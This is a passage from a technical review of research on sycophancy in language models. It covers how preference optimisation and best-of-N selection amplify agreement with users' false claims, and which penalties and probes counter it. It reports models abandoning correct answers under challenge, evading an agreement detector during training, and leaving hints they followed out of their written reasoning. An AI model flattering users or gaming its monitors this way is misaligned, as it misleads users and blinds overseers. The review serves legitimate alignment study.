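Training on labels from annotators who check 30% of claims nearly doubles the rate of incorrect agreement, while training on labels from those who check half almost eliminates it. The two groups' choices differ by 16 percentage points, but the trained models' rates differ by 54. With weaker optimisation (β = 1), the same labels would give rates of 35% and 22%. Stronger optimisation amplifies the annotators' preference, whether they lean towards correction or towards incorrect agreement.

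### Why a confident model barely moves

The factor $p(1-p)$ in the formula is largest when the model is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, and close to zero when it nearly always does one or the other. Labels that raise agreement from 30% to 59% in one model would raise it from 1% to only about 3% in another. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification effectively disappears when a model is confident in a correct answer regardless of what the user believes.

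That is true at moderate strengths, but confidence only delays the effect. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor whatever the starting odds. At β = 20, the model that began at 1% would agree 56% of the time. Confidence also makes mistakes harder to correct. A model that confirms a false claim 99% of the time would still confirm it 93% of the time after training at β = 5 on labels that favour correction.

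Across a set of prompts, weak optimisation weights each prompt's tilt in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model agrees with the user. A question on which the model is evenly split therefore gets about 25 times the weight of one on which it agrees 1% of the time. Biased labels cause most of their harm on claims the model was already unsure how to handle.

### How a few extreme scores reverse the result

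The reward tilt is an average, so it reliably predicts the direction of change only when β is small or when answers within each kind have similar scores. In the example with some very bad agreeing answers, the tilt was −0.28, so weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. But at β = 5, agreement would rise from 30% to 88%, because training discards the bad agreeing answers and keeps the well-written ones, which score higher than the corrections.

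Rare high scores can also reverse the result. Shapira and colleagues show this with a case where every agreeing answer scores 1 and nearly every correction scores 0, but a few score far higher. Suppose 1% of corrections score 5 and the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time. The last column below swaps the two kinds of answer.

| β | Agreement when 1% of corrections score 5 | Agreement when 1% of agreeing answers score 5 |
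|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 22% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 2 | 1% | 93% |

At β = 2, an answer that scores 5 has a multiplier of about 22,000, compared with about 7 for an answer that scores 1, so the exceptional answers become the most common even though they were rare before training. In the worrying case, shown in the last column, a developer would find that the reward model scored corrections higher on average and that light training reduced incorrect agreement, but heavier training on the same reward would make the model confirm almost every false claim.

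Best-of-N selection has the same weakness. By Theorem 3, drawing N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one multiplies an answer's probability by N × rank^(N − 1), where rank is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. Suppose a model's answers fall into ten equally common groups ordered by score, and only those in the highest-scoring group and the two lowest-scoring groups agree with the user. Agreement is 30% with one draw, falls to 23% with two, and rises to 35% with four and 81% with sixteen. Testing only with small N would therefore miss the increase at larger N.

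### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured the tilt in three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts were factual questions to which the user added a tentative guess, and conversations in which the user questioned the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, 64 with instructions to support the user's stance and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first and correct the user.

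The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user offered a guess, and it was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. Although correcting the user scored higher on most prompts, agreeing with the user's mistake scored higher often enough for optimisation to make such agreement more common on many questions.

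The 30 to 40% figure is a rough estimate. The two sets of instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their verdict, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or emotional tone. A reward model that gives higher scores to encouraging language would therefore seem to favour agreement. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, and it's unclear from the paper whether those prompts count towards the figure. In another, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't really a false claim.

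They next tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt, drew N answers to each from a separate fine-tuned model, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts with a positive tilt and decreased on those with a negative one. This result is partly built in, because the same reward model measured the tilt and chose the answers. But the tilt was measured on answers that another model wrote under instructions to agree or correct, and it still predicted how sycophancy would change among answers written without such instructions.

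The result also helps explain why Sharma and colleagues' selection experiment increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, since the tilt can differ between kinds of prompt. The evidence about training itself is weaker. Shapira and colleagues found that one fine-tuned model was less sycophantic than a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, but a single pair can't show that the tilt was the cause. They also derive a penalty on incorrect agreement that would cancel the increase, but they haven't tested it in training.

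### Sycophancy before preference training

The theorems take the starting model's rate of agreement as given. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports sycophancy scores at each training stage, which show how sycophantic models are before preference training begins. The table gives these scores, as percentages, for the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model after preference training, and the final model. The final OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models had also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

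| Test | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rebuttals (SycEval) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Users' opinions (Perez) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
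| Personal advice (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The figures given earlier come from the fourth and fifth columns. Before preference training, scores were already at least 92% of their later values, and they then rose in four of nine rows, by 2.2 to 7.2 points. The largest increase after SFT came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points. Judging by its name, this stage does not use human or model approval of answers.

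Only SycEval measures agreement with false claims. It asked models 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions, then disputed their correct answers with rebuttals that each named a wrong answer. Some rebuttals were backed by an invented expert or citation. In the opinion test, users describe their background and beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports. ELEPHANT measures whether advice validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing of a situation. Preference training reduced agreement with false rebuttals in two of the three model families, which is the strongest evidence in the table against the view that preference training causes incorrect agreement.

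Some of these comparisons are less reliable than they look. An opinion score of 50% is neutral, so dividing the score after SFT by the later score understates how much later training adds. Tülu 3 had 92% of its later opinion score after SFT, but only 83% of its later excess over 50%. SycEval counts only questions that a model first answered correctly, and those differ between checkpoints. For base models, the researchers ended the SycEval prompt with "Revised Answer:", which encourages the model to change its answer and may inflate base models' scores. Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. On posts where other people had judged the writer to be in the wrong, preference training made OLMo 3 validate the writer 13.6 points more often but accept the writer's framing 17.2 points less often.

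The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates siding with a user's opinion from opposing it, then measured how far each training example lay along it. On average, SFT data and preference data scored about the same. But training used between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets.

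This is suggestive, but the direction may capture warmth as well as sycophancy, since high-scoring examples often contained words such as "glad" and "pleased" and low-scoring ones were drier. Counting examples also assumes that each example has the same effect in both stages, although preference training learns from the contrast between two answers. In all three families, the chosen answers scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones, so the preference data did push towards sycophancy.

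### Whether the findings conflict

Shapira and colleagues predict how preference training changes a model from its starting point, and their theory allows change in either direction, so four increases out of nine are compatible with it. However, the results contradict the stronger and more common claim that sycophancy comes mainly from preference training, at least for these models.

How far this extends to other models is uncertain. The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters and learned from fixed pairs of answers through DPO or a close variant, while ChatGPT's developers also optimise against reward signals during reinforcement learning. Human approval could also have entered through the SFT data, since frontier models that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizeable part of it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure this influence. As a first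 check, they scored a dataset of human preferences from Stanford and found that it scored lower for sycophancy than either the SFT or the preference data, but this doesn't show what the frontier models had learned from their own annotators.

The preference pairs in two of the families are also weak evidence about human annotators. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that GPT models judged the pairs for Tülu 3 and nearly half of those for OLMo 3. For a similar number of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers used a method called delta learning, in which nobody judges the answers. They took the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, assuming that the larger model's answer would be better.

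Three of the four increases in the table are for OLMo 3, so the source of its pairs matters. Blank and colleagues tested the same OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study could answer correctly. They challenged each answer with 11 prompts that didn't suggest an alternative, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again", and with six that named a wrong option. The figures are the percentage of correct answers that the model changed to incorrect ones.

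| Model | Challenge | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | No answer named | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Wrong answer named | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | No answer named | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Wrong answer named | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

OLMo 3's rate more than doubled during DPO when the user's objection didn't name an answer, but when it did, the rate was already near the maximum and couldn't rise much. The rebuttals in SycEval always name a wrong answer, which may partly explain why *Don't Blame The Preferences* found an increase of only 3.3 points on that test. It can't fully explain the small increase, because OLMo 3's SycEval score was only 60.5% after SFT and had plenty of room to rise. Both studies found that preference training reduced Tülu 3's tendency to abandon correct answers, so their results differ mostly in the size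 of the effect on OLMo 3, which depends heavily on how the user objects.

### Sycophancy from pairs that don't contain it

OLMo 3's preference data contains almost no examples of a model giving in to a user. Only 4% of the pairs have several turns, and Blank and colleagues found 11 pairs in which the user corrected the model on a fact. In those, both answers complied with the user, and the chosen one was simply better written.

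They then used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every pair for the kind of agreement that Shapira and colleagues describe. About 6% of chosen answers endorsed something the user believed, as did about 6% of rejected answers. When only one answer in a pair endorsed the user's premise, it was the chosen answer 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false. The pairs therefore strongly favour correct agreement over incorrect agreement, as a good reward should, but OLMo 3 still became more likely to abandon correct answers.

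This doesn't contradict Theorem 4 of Shapira and colleagues, which concerns a reward fitted separately to unlimited comparisons on each prompt. The theorem doesn't cover what a model learns about conversations that rarely appear in its data. In practice, one network handles all prompts, so comparisons about recipes or computer code can change how it responds when a user says "I think you are wrong."

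Blank and colleagues propose an explanation based on the reward implicit in DPO. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the choices is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. Training on that reward moves all of the student's behaviour towards the chosen model and away from the rejected one, including behaviour that no pair shows. When users challenged a correct answer without naming another, Qwen3-32B gave it up 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6% of the time.

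To test this, they trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 on pairs from different combinations of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. When Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the student abandoned 38.1% of its correct answers. Reversing the roles reduced this to 0.6%, but it is not a remedy because the student's accuracy on the full exam fell from 56.3% after SFT to 39.3%. Part of that drop occurred because many of its replies no longer contained a readable answer.

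The contrast between chosen and rejected answers seems to matter. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised OLMo 3's rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the increase under DPO. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad answers produced rates between 32% and 45%. Tülu 3's original preference training had lowered its rate, but when Blank and colleagues retrained the model on delta-learning pairs, the rate rose from 11.4% to 27.0%.

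Trying to find and delete the responsible examples didn't work either. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers matched the change in the model's activations after DPO. Removing the top 60,000 had little effect on sycophancy, although the same technique had removed most of another unwanted behaviour in earlier work. When they trained on a random sample of 10,000 delta-learning pairs, the rate rose only from 12.5% to 14.3%, but with 75,000 pairs it rose to 31.1%. The effect seems to build up from very small contributions spread across the data.

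It is less clear that the student learned sycophancy. Qwen3-0.6B hardly ever changed its answer when the user named no alternative, but when the user named a wrong option, it adopted that option 59.1% of the time. A model with firm beliefs wouldn't behave like that. It may have repeated its answer unless the user gave it a letter to copy. If so, the student may have learned from the larger model to treat a challenge as a request for a different answer.

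The retrained Tülu 3 supports this reading. It abandoned more answers when the user named no alternative, but when the user named a wrong answer, the rate fell from 71.4% to 59.7%. Blank and colleagues argue that the choice of challenge doesn't affect their conclusions, because models mostly kept the same order under both kinds. But for this model, the choice determines whether training appears to have reduced or increased sycophancy. All 1,000 questions started from a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the students became more willing to accept valid corrections.

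Even with these doubts, the result makes checking the training data a weaker safeguard. Developers could label every user's claim as true or false, confirm that the preferred answers agree with the true claims and correct the false ones, and still produce a model that gives in more easily. They would have to test the trained model too. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teacher models with similar levels of sycophancy, or having a judge select answers from a large pool of models. Their evidence covers only two model families, student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and one kind of test.

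### Rewarding agreement with planted wrong answers

Annotators' preferences reflect many qualities besides agreement. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, avoided this complication by rewarding incorrect agreement directly. The prompts contained planted wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B received +1 for agreeing with one, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. The model was trained with GRPO for 750 steps, with four answers per prompt.

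Sahoo gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.1, which corresponds to β = 10 in Shapira and colleagues' formula. If training reaches the exact solution, a 2-point lead for agreement multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the model would confirm practically every planted answer. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so this calculation is rough, but no plausible correction would change the direction of the effect.

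The main results don't test this prediction because they don't include how often the trained model agreed with users. They measure calibration on 1,000 exam questions, meaning whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. Calibration matters for agreement because a model can't apply a sensible threshold for accepting a claim if its probabilities are unreliable. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.7 percentage points before training, 9.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, and 10.3 after the sycophantic reward. Accuracy fell from 55.6% to 54.9%.

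The changes in calibration could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 against the original model and 0.41 against the fine-tuned one), so the "collapse" in the title is what Sahoo expects from longer training, not an observed result. Sahoo suggests that the reward had little effect because the model already tended to correct the planted answer, as it did in two of three prompts sampled before training. Three prompts are far too few to establish this, but the explanation is plausible. If a model corrects the user 99% of the time, all four of its sampled answers will be corrections on 96% of prompts, leaving no agreement on those prompts for the reward to reinforce.

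## Rewards that use a known answer

Sahoo had planted the wrong answers, so the reward could identify incorrect agreement exactly. A trainer who knows which answers are wrong can also use that knowledge to discourage incorrect agreement, and an early attempt did so without changing the reward.

### Training examples with right and wrong users

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned the labels of 17 public language-task datasets into claims. If a dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive, then the claim that the sentence has positive sentiment is true, and adding "not" makes it false. An invented linguistics professor then agreed or disagreed with the claim, but the target answer always followed the label. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models with 8 to 540 billion parameters, on five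 parts of this data to one part ordinary instruction data.

They tested the models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before fine-tuning, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of these sums when the prompt contained no opinion, but every model tended to accept them when the user endorsed them. After fine-tuning, the larger models rejected them almost every time, whether or not the user endorsed them, although the fine-tuning data contained no mathematics. The models also became 4.7% to 10.0% less likely to repeat users' views on survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, interpret the survey result less favourably, because the improvement on language research didn't extend to the other two subjects.

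A model that rejected every sum would have passed the main test too. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run the experiment with true sums. In preliminary trials the models, especially the small ones, couldn't reliably recognise true sums even when the user gave no opinion. It may be harder to confirm that 49 + 48 is 97 than to see that it isn't 2 million. The result therefore shows that the larger models stopped accepting obviously false sums, but not that they still accepted true ones. It is somewhat reassuring that the training data included true claims that the model had to accept.

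If the method works, it works because the professor's opinion is unrelated to the truth. In Bayes' rule, the opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a model that gives it any weight makes more mistakes than one that ignores it. But the model can learn this only from claims it can judge without the opinion. Wei and colleagues therefore removed the opinions from 100,000 examples, asked each model about the claims alone, and dropped the examples it got wrong. Without this filter, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the sums.

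The 8-billion-parameter model ended up agreeing with every false sum, with or without the filter. Wei and colleagues suspect it had been guessing. A guess between two options passes a single test half the time, so the filter would have kept many claims that the model could only guess at. Vennemeyer and colleagues' stricter filter, which samples 50 replies, would have removed nearly all of them.

The filter also limits what the model can learn from the examples. They train it to ignore the user's opinion when it can already answer correctly, but they don't directly train it to handle claims it is unsure about, where the user's opinion may be useful evidence.

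### The same balance in preference pairs

Pandey (2026) applied the idea to DPO in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, using TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with known answers. Pandey made two prompts from each question, one in which the user believed a wrong answer and one in which the user believed the right one. Both ended by asking "Am I correct?" The chosen reply corrected the user when they were wrong and agreed when they were right, while the rejected reply agreed when they were wrong and disagreed when they were right.

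Both prompts are necessary because, with mistaken users alone, training could always lower the loss by giving disagreement a larger fixed lead over agreement. With both prompts, a lead fixed at 2 on every prompt has a loss of about 0.13 when the user is wrong and 2.13 when the user is right. The average is 1.13, which is worse than the 0.69 for no lead. Only a lead that favors disagreement when the user is wrong and agreement when the user is right reduces the loss on both prompts.

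After training on 1,000 pairs, Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate of agreement with wrong opinions fell from 28% to 2%, and the much smaller Gemma-2-2B's fell from 52% to 28%. Pandey set aside only 50 questions for evaluation, so these rates are probably rough. They also cover only mistaken users, so they can't show whether the models learned to confirm users who were right, which half the pairs trained them to do.

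Pandey mainly studied what happened inside the models. Pandey trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether the user's opinion was wrong, then tested it on plain true and false statements with no user involved. In Mistral, it ranked a false statement above a true one 84.4% of the time before DPO and 83.6% afterwards. In Gemma, it did so 67.4% of the time before and 64.8% afterwards. Guessing would give 50%. For comparison, Pandey trained copies of both models on the same prompts with the chosen and rejected replies shuffled at random. This changed the classifier's score by at most 0.2 percentage points, so DPO itself doesn't disturb the signal much.

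Training on known answers seems to have changed how the models use their knowledge that a claim is false, but not the knowledge itself. Another of Pandey's experiments supports this. Switching off a small set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but accuracy on plain statements only went from 69% to 70%. The evidence is better for Mistral than for Gemma, whose classifier was weak to begin with. Pandey warns that the improvement may be fragile, because a prompt that restores the old path from recognizing a false claim to agreeing with it could bring the sycophancy back.

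### A penalty on false claims only

Shapira and colleagues correct the reward model's score and leave the comparisons unchanged. In their Theorem 6, they require that training not make the model agree more often on a prompt with a false claim than it did at the start. Among policies that satisfy this constraint, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce, so that the correction preserves as much as possible of what else training taught.

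The solution is ordinary training on a corrected score:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \, A(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the claim in } x \text{ is false}]$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. To find λ, start from the odds of agreement. Ordinary training multiplies them by $m_{\text{agree}}/m_{\text{correct}}$, the ratio between the average multipliers $e^{\beta r}$ of the two kinds of answer. Subtracting λ from the score of every agreeing answer shrinks $m_{\text{agree}}$ by a factor of $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so the odds after training become

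$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{-\beta\lambda}\,\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

They return to their starting value when the last two factors cancel, which gives

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

The maximum is there because training that already reduces incorrect agreement needs no penalty. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so the best-written agreeing answers keep their advantage over other agreeing answers, and the best corrections keep theirs over other corrections. The penalty changes only the split between agreement and correction, and only as much as the constraint requires.

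In the running example, annotators check 30% of claims, the reward tilt on false claims is 0.24, and training at β = 5 raises incorrect agreement from 30% to 59%. If scores are constant within each kind of answer, the ratio of multipliers is $e^{0.24\beta}$ and the penalty is 0.24. Training with this penalty leaves incorrect agreement at 30%.

But 30% is still a high rate of confirming false claims. The theorem only keeps training from increasing sycophancy; it doesn't reduce the sycophancy the model began with. In the small open models examined in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, so restoring the earlier rate would have removed little of it. A larger penalty can push the rate below where it began. At β = 5, reducing it from 30% to 1% takes a λ of about 0.99.

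The penalty equals the tilt only when scores within each kind are similar. In the earlier case, corrections all score 1, while 1% of agreeing answers score 5 and the rest score 0, so agreeing answers score 0.95 less than corrections on average. At β = 1 no penalty is needed, but at β = 2 the rare high scores dominate and the penalty λ has to be about 1.70. A trainer who estimated λ from 64 agreeing answers would have a 53% chance of seeing none of the high-scoring ones and concluding that the reward was safe.

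Calculating a separate λ for every prompt also takes a lot of computation, and Shapira and colleagues doubt that such penalties would generalise to new prompts. They suggest a single λ for all false claims, which keeps the average rate of agreement at its starting value. Suppose half of the false claims have a tilt of 0.24 and the other half 0.64, with everything else as before. A shared penalty of 0.48 keeps the average at 30%, but the model agrees with 11% of the first half and 49% of the second.

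### When the model can't tell which claims are false

Theorem 6 treats each prompt separately, which assumes that the model can change its behaviour on a false claim without changing its behaviour on true claims that are equally plausible to it. If the model can't distinguish these claims, its behaviour depends on the average reward across both, so the reward for correct agreement also matters.

Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, any agreement earns a bonus of $k$, and agreement with a false claim costs $m$. Using the formula for the bar, the probability above which agreeing earns more than rejecting, we get

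$$\text{bar} = \frac{1-k+m}{2+m}$$

Setting $m=k$ turns the flat bonus into truth-conditioned approval but, as before, leaves the bar at $1/(2+k)$, below 1/2, because a model that is unsure will agree for the chance of earning the bonus on a true claim. Setting $m=2k$ moves the bar to $(1+k)/(2+2k)$, which is exactly 1/2, so a bonus of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1. Half of the penalty cancels the bonus on false claims, and the other half offsets the bonus on true ones.

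The running example needs a far larger penalty than the one in Theorem 6. Its reward model scores agreement 1.82 above rejection when the claim is true and 0.24 above correction when it is false. Subtracting 0.24 on false claims makes the two replies score equally there, so a model that is unsure loses nothing by agreeing wrongly and gains 1.82 by agreeing correctly. Its best policy is then to agree with any claim that has some chance of being true. For agreement to be the better choice only when the claim is more likely true than false, the penalty has to be about 2.06, more than eight times as large. This does no harm on claims that the model recognises as false, since it only lowers the score of agreement relative to correction. But it makes labelling mistakes more harmful, because agreeing with a true claim that the trainer has marked as false now scores lower than contradicting it.

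### Detecting agreement

To apply the penalty, a trainer must know whether the claim is true and whether the answer agrees with the user. For detecting agreement, Shapira and colleagues mention using a language model as a judge, a small trained classifier, or a linear probe, which scores text by a weighted sum of a network's activations.

Papadatos and Freedman built such a probe inside the reward model. They trained it to separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers in four datasets, two with multiple-choice questions and two with open-ended ones. Its output is a sycophancy score $S$, positive for sycophantic answers and negative for the rest, and the new reward is $R - \lambda S$. They chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty would vary three quarters as much as the original reward across 32 answers about the same poem.

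The main experiment used UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, to choose among up to 32 answers from OpenChat-3.5. OpenChat-3.5 commented on each of 300 poems three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they liked the poem, and once after they said they disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. Papadatos and Freedman counted how often the comments were more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user gave no opinion, and subtracted how often they were more positive when the user disliked it than when the user gave no opinion. The difference is about zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 points for one that follows it completely. As the number of answers grew, selecting with the original reward increased the difference, while selecting with the corrected reward reduced it.

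Papadatos and Freedman's formula has no term for whether the user is right. The probe could still be sensitive to truth if it learned from the datasets to respond specifically to agreement with falsehoods, and they did want it to avoid using plain agreement as a cue. Their evidence that it does is one answer in which the words about authenticity and integrity got the least sycophantic scores. Poems can't settle the matter, because a user who likes a poem isn't making a true or false claim. Shapira and colleagues cite the experiment as an empirical validation of their global penalty, but it supports only the subtraction, because their penalty applies to false claims and Papadatos and Freedman's applies to every prompt.

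How much the missing condition matters depends on what the annotators already knew. The table uses the earlier example, in which annotators who don't check choose agreement 80% of the time, and shows how far agreement leads for each kind of claim. A flat penalty is a penalty on all agreement.

| Share of claims checked | Lead on true claims | Lead on false claims | Flat penalties that favour the right reply to both | Penalty on false claims only that puts the bar at 1/2 |
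|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.39 | +1.39 | None | 2.77 |
| 0.3 | +1.82 | +0.24 | Between 0.24 and 1.82 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | +2.20 | −0.41 | None needed; anything below 2.20 works | 1.79 |

A flat penalty can work well if the annotators' choices already separate true claims from false ones. In the middle row, a flat penalty of 1.03 puts the bar at 1/2. But the trainer can't find the range of penalties that work without knowing the answers for at least a sample of claims, and that range changes with the subject. If annotators check nothing, there is no such range. A penalty conditioned on truth can add a distinction that the labels lack, but a flat penalty can't, because it only shifts the scores.

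Any real detector of agreement will make mistakes, and Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against it risks rewarding the systematic ones. Agreement can be hard to recognise, since a user may only imply a claim and a reply may endorse it through what it includes or leaves out.

Even a small detector error rate can defeat the penalty. Suppose the detector misses 5% of agreeing answers, perhaps those that omit "you're right" but still treat the user's claim as true. With the penalty of 0.99 from before, a perfect detector would reduce incorrect agreement from 30% to 1% at β = 5. The imperfect one would reduce it only to 7.5%, and nearly nine tenths of the remaining agreement would be the kind it misses. A trainer using the same detector to monitor progress would see a rate of 0.9%. At β = 20, the model would agree with 73% of false claims, and the detector would flag almost none of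 that agreement.

Papadatos and Freedman's probe reads the activations of a separate reward model, so the model being trained can't tamper with it, but that model can still find wording that the probe misjudges. Their experiment did little to test this weakness, because choosing the best of 32 answers can make any one answer at most 32 times as likely. They note that other researchers have found probes to be brittle and leave robustness to further work.

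### Checking only the final answer

A program that compares final answers with a key can score them without detecting agreement with the user. The usual formula, as given in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), has only two terms, one for matching the key and one for correct formatting, so the user's opinion doesn't affect the reward.

| Final answer | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user's answer | 1 | 0 |
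| A different answer, true | Impossible | 1 |
| A different answer, false | 0 | 0 |

A reward that uses a known answer gives equal credit for correct agreement and correct disagreement, and no credit for either kind of error. If such a reward still favoured agreement with false claims, Shapira and colleagues would call it a failure of specification, because the checker was supposed to distinguish these outcomes.

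The reward can only teach this on prompts that contain opinions. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose during its training with checkable rewards, so having an answer key for some prompts doesn't protect a model on others. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested outcome rewards on sycophancy. Reinforcement learning with GRPO and a search through possible reasoning steps guided by the same kind of reward both clearly beat the supervised fine-tuning methods. The search produced gains of 15 to 30 percentage points, but its accuracy still ended up between 25% and 44%. Simply asking a model to reason step by step often made results worse, by up to 6.4%.

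A checker that tests only the final answer can't distinguish a model that worked out the answer from one that copied it from a user who happened to be right. It also can't detect flawed reasoning in ordinary problems. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found correct answers at the end of seriously flawed reasoning, and on the problems that models failed to learn, the reasoning didn't improve during training. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), small Qwen models trained with final-answer rewards sometimes wrote reasoning that only restated the task, such as a remark that the player needs to solve the puzzle.

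A model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal the user's influence either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) planted hints in prompts and found that models followed hints that appealed to pleasing the user 45.5% of the time, more than any other type, but acknowledged them only 43.6% of the time. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that when reasoning moved a model's internal state away from an initial sycophantic answer, the written reasoning rarely corrected the user's bias explicitly.

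Including mistaken users in the data lowers the reward for indiscriminately copying users' answers, but a model that is unsure can still gain by copying. Suppose a user asks whether a treaty dates from a certain year. The model gives that year a 35% chance, its best alternative 25%, and many other years small chances. If the reward is 1 for the correct year and 0 otherwise, confirming the user's year earns 0.35 on average, naming the alternative earns 0.25, and admitting doubt earns 0. The reward therefore favours confirming a claim that the model considers 65% likely to be false. If the model were instead rewarded for correctly judging whether the claim is true, rejecting it would earn 0.65 on average.

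The balance of right and wrong users needed to make their opinions uninformative also depends on how many possible answers a question has. For claims that are equally often true and false, half the users should be right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess is right only a quarter of the time, so a user who is right half the time is a far better guide. A model that doesn't know the answer should copy the user, and an outcome reward will train it to. To make opinions uninformative here, the trainer would have to make only 25% of the users right, and even fewer on open-ended questions. Copying may be reasonable if real users are as reliable as those in the training data, but the model learns it from a proportion that the trainer chose.

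Some current models do behave this way when they are unsure. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compared models' answers to questions based on online searches, with and without a user's incorrect belief in the prompt. With reasoning on, 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's changed to the user's mistake. For all three models in the study, this rate was higher with reasoning on than off. The study compares ways of running finished models, so it can't show whether outcome rewards are responsible. Ignorance doesn't fully explain the behavior, at least for Qwen, because adding an instruction against sycophancy while keeping the false belief in the prompt raised its share of correct answers by 7.2 percentage points with reasoning on.

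## Rewards that compare answers with and without the user's opinion

The rewards in the previous section work only if someone knows the true answer. A developer who doesn't know it can ask the model the same question twice, once without the user's opinion and once with it, and reward the model for giving the same answer both times. The answer given without the opinion then serves as the reference answer. If that answer is that Australia's capital is Canberra, the reward favours correcting a user who says Sydney and agreeing with a user who says Canberra.

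*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, states the idea formally. It calls two prompts equivalent if they mean the same thing and differ only in the preference the user reveals. It then defines sycophancy as a failure to treat equivalent prompts alike, regardless of whether the answers are true.

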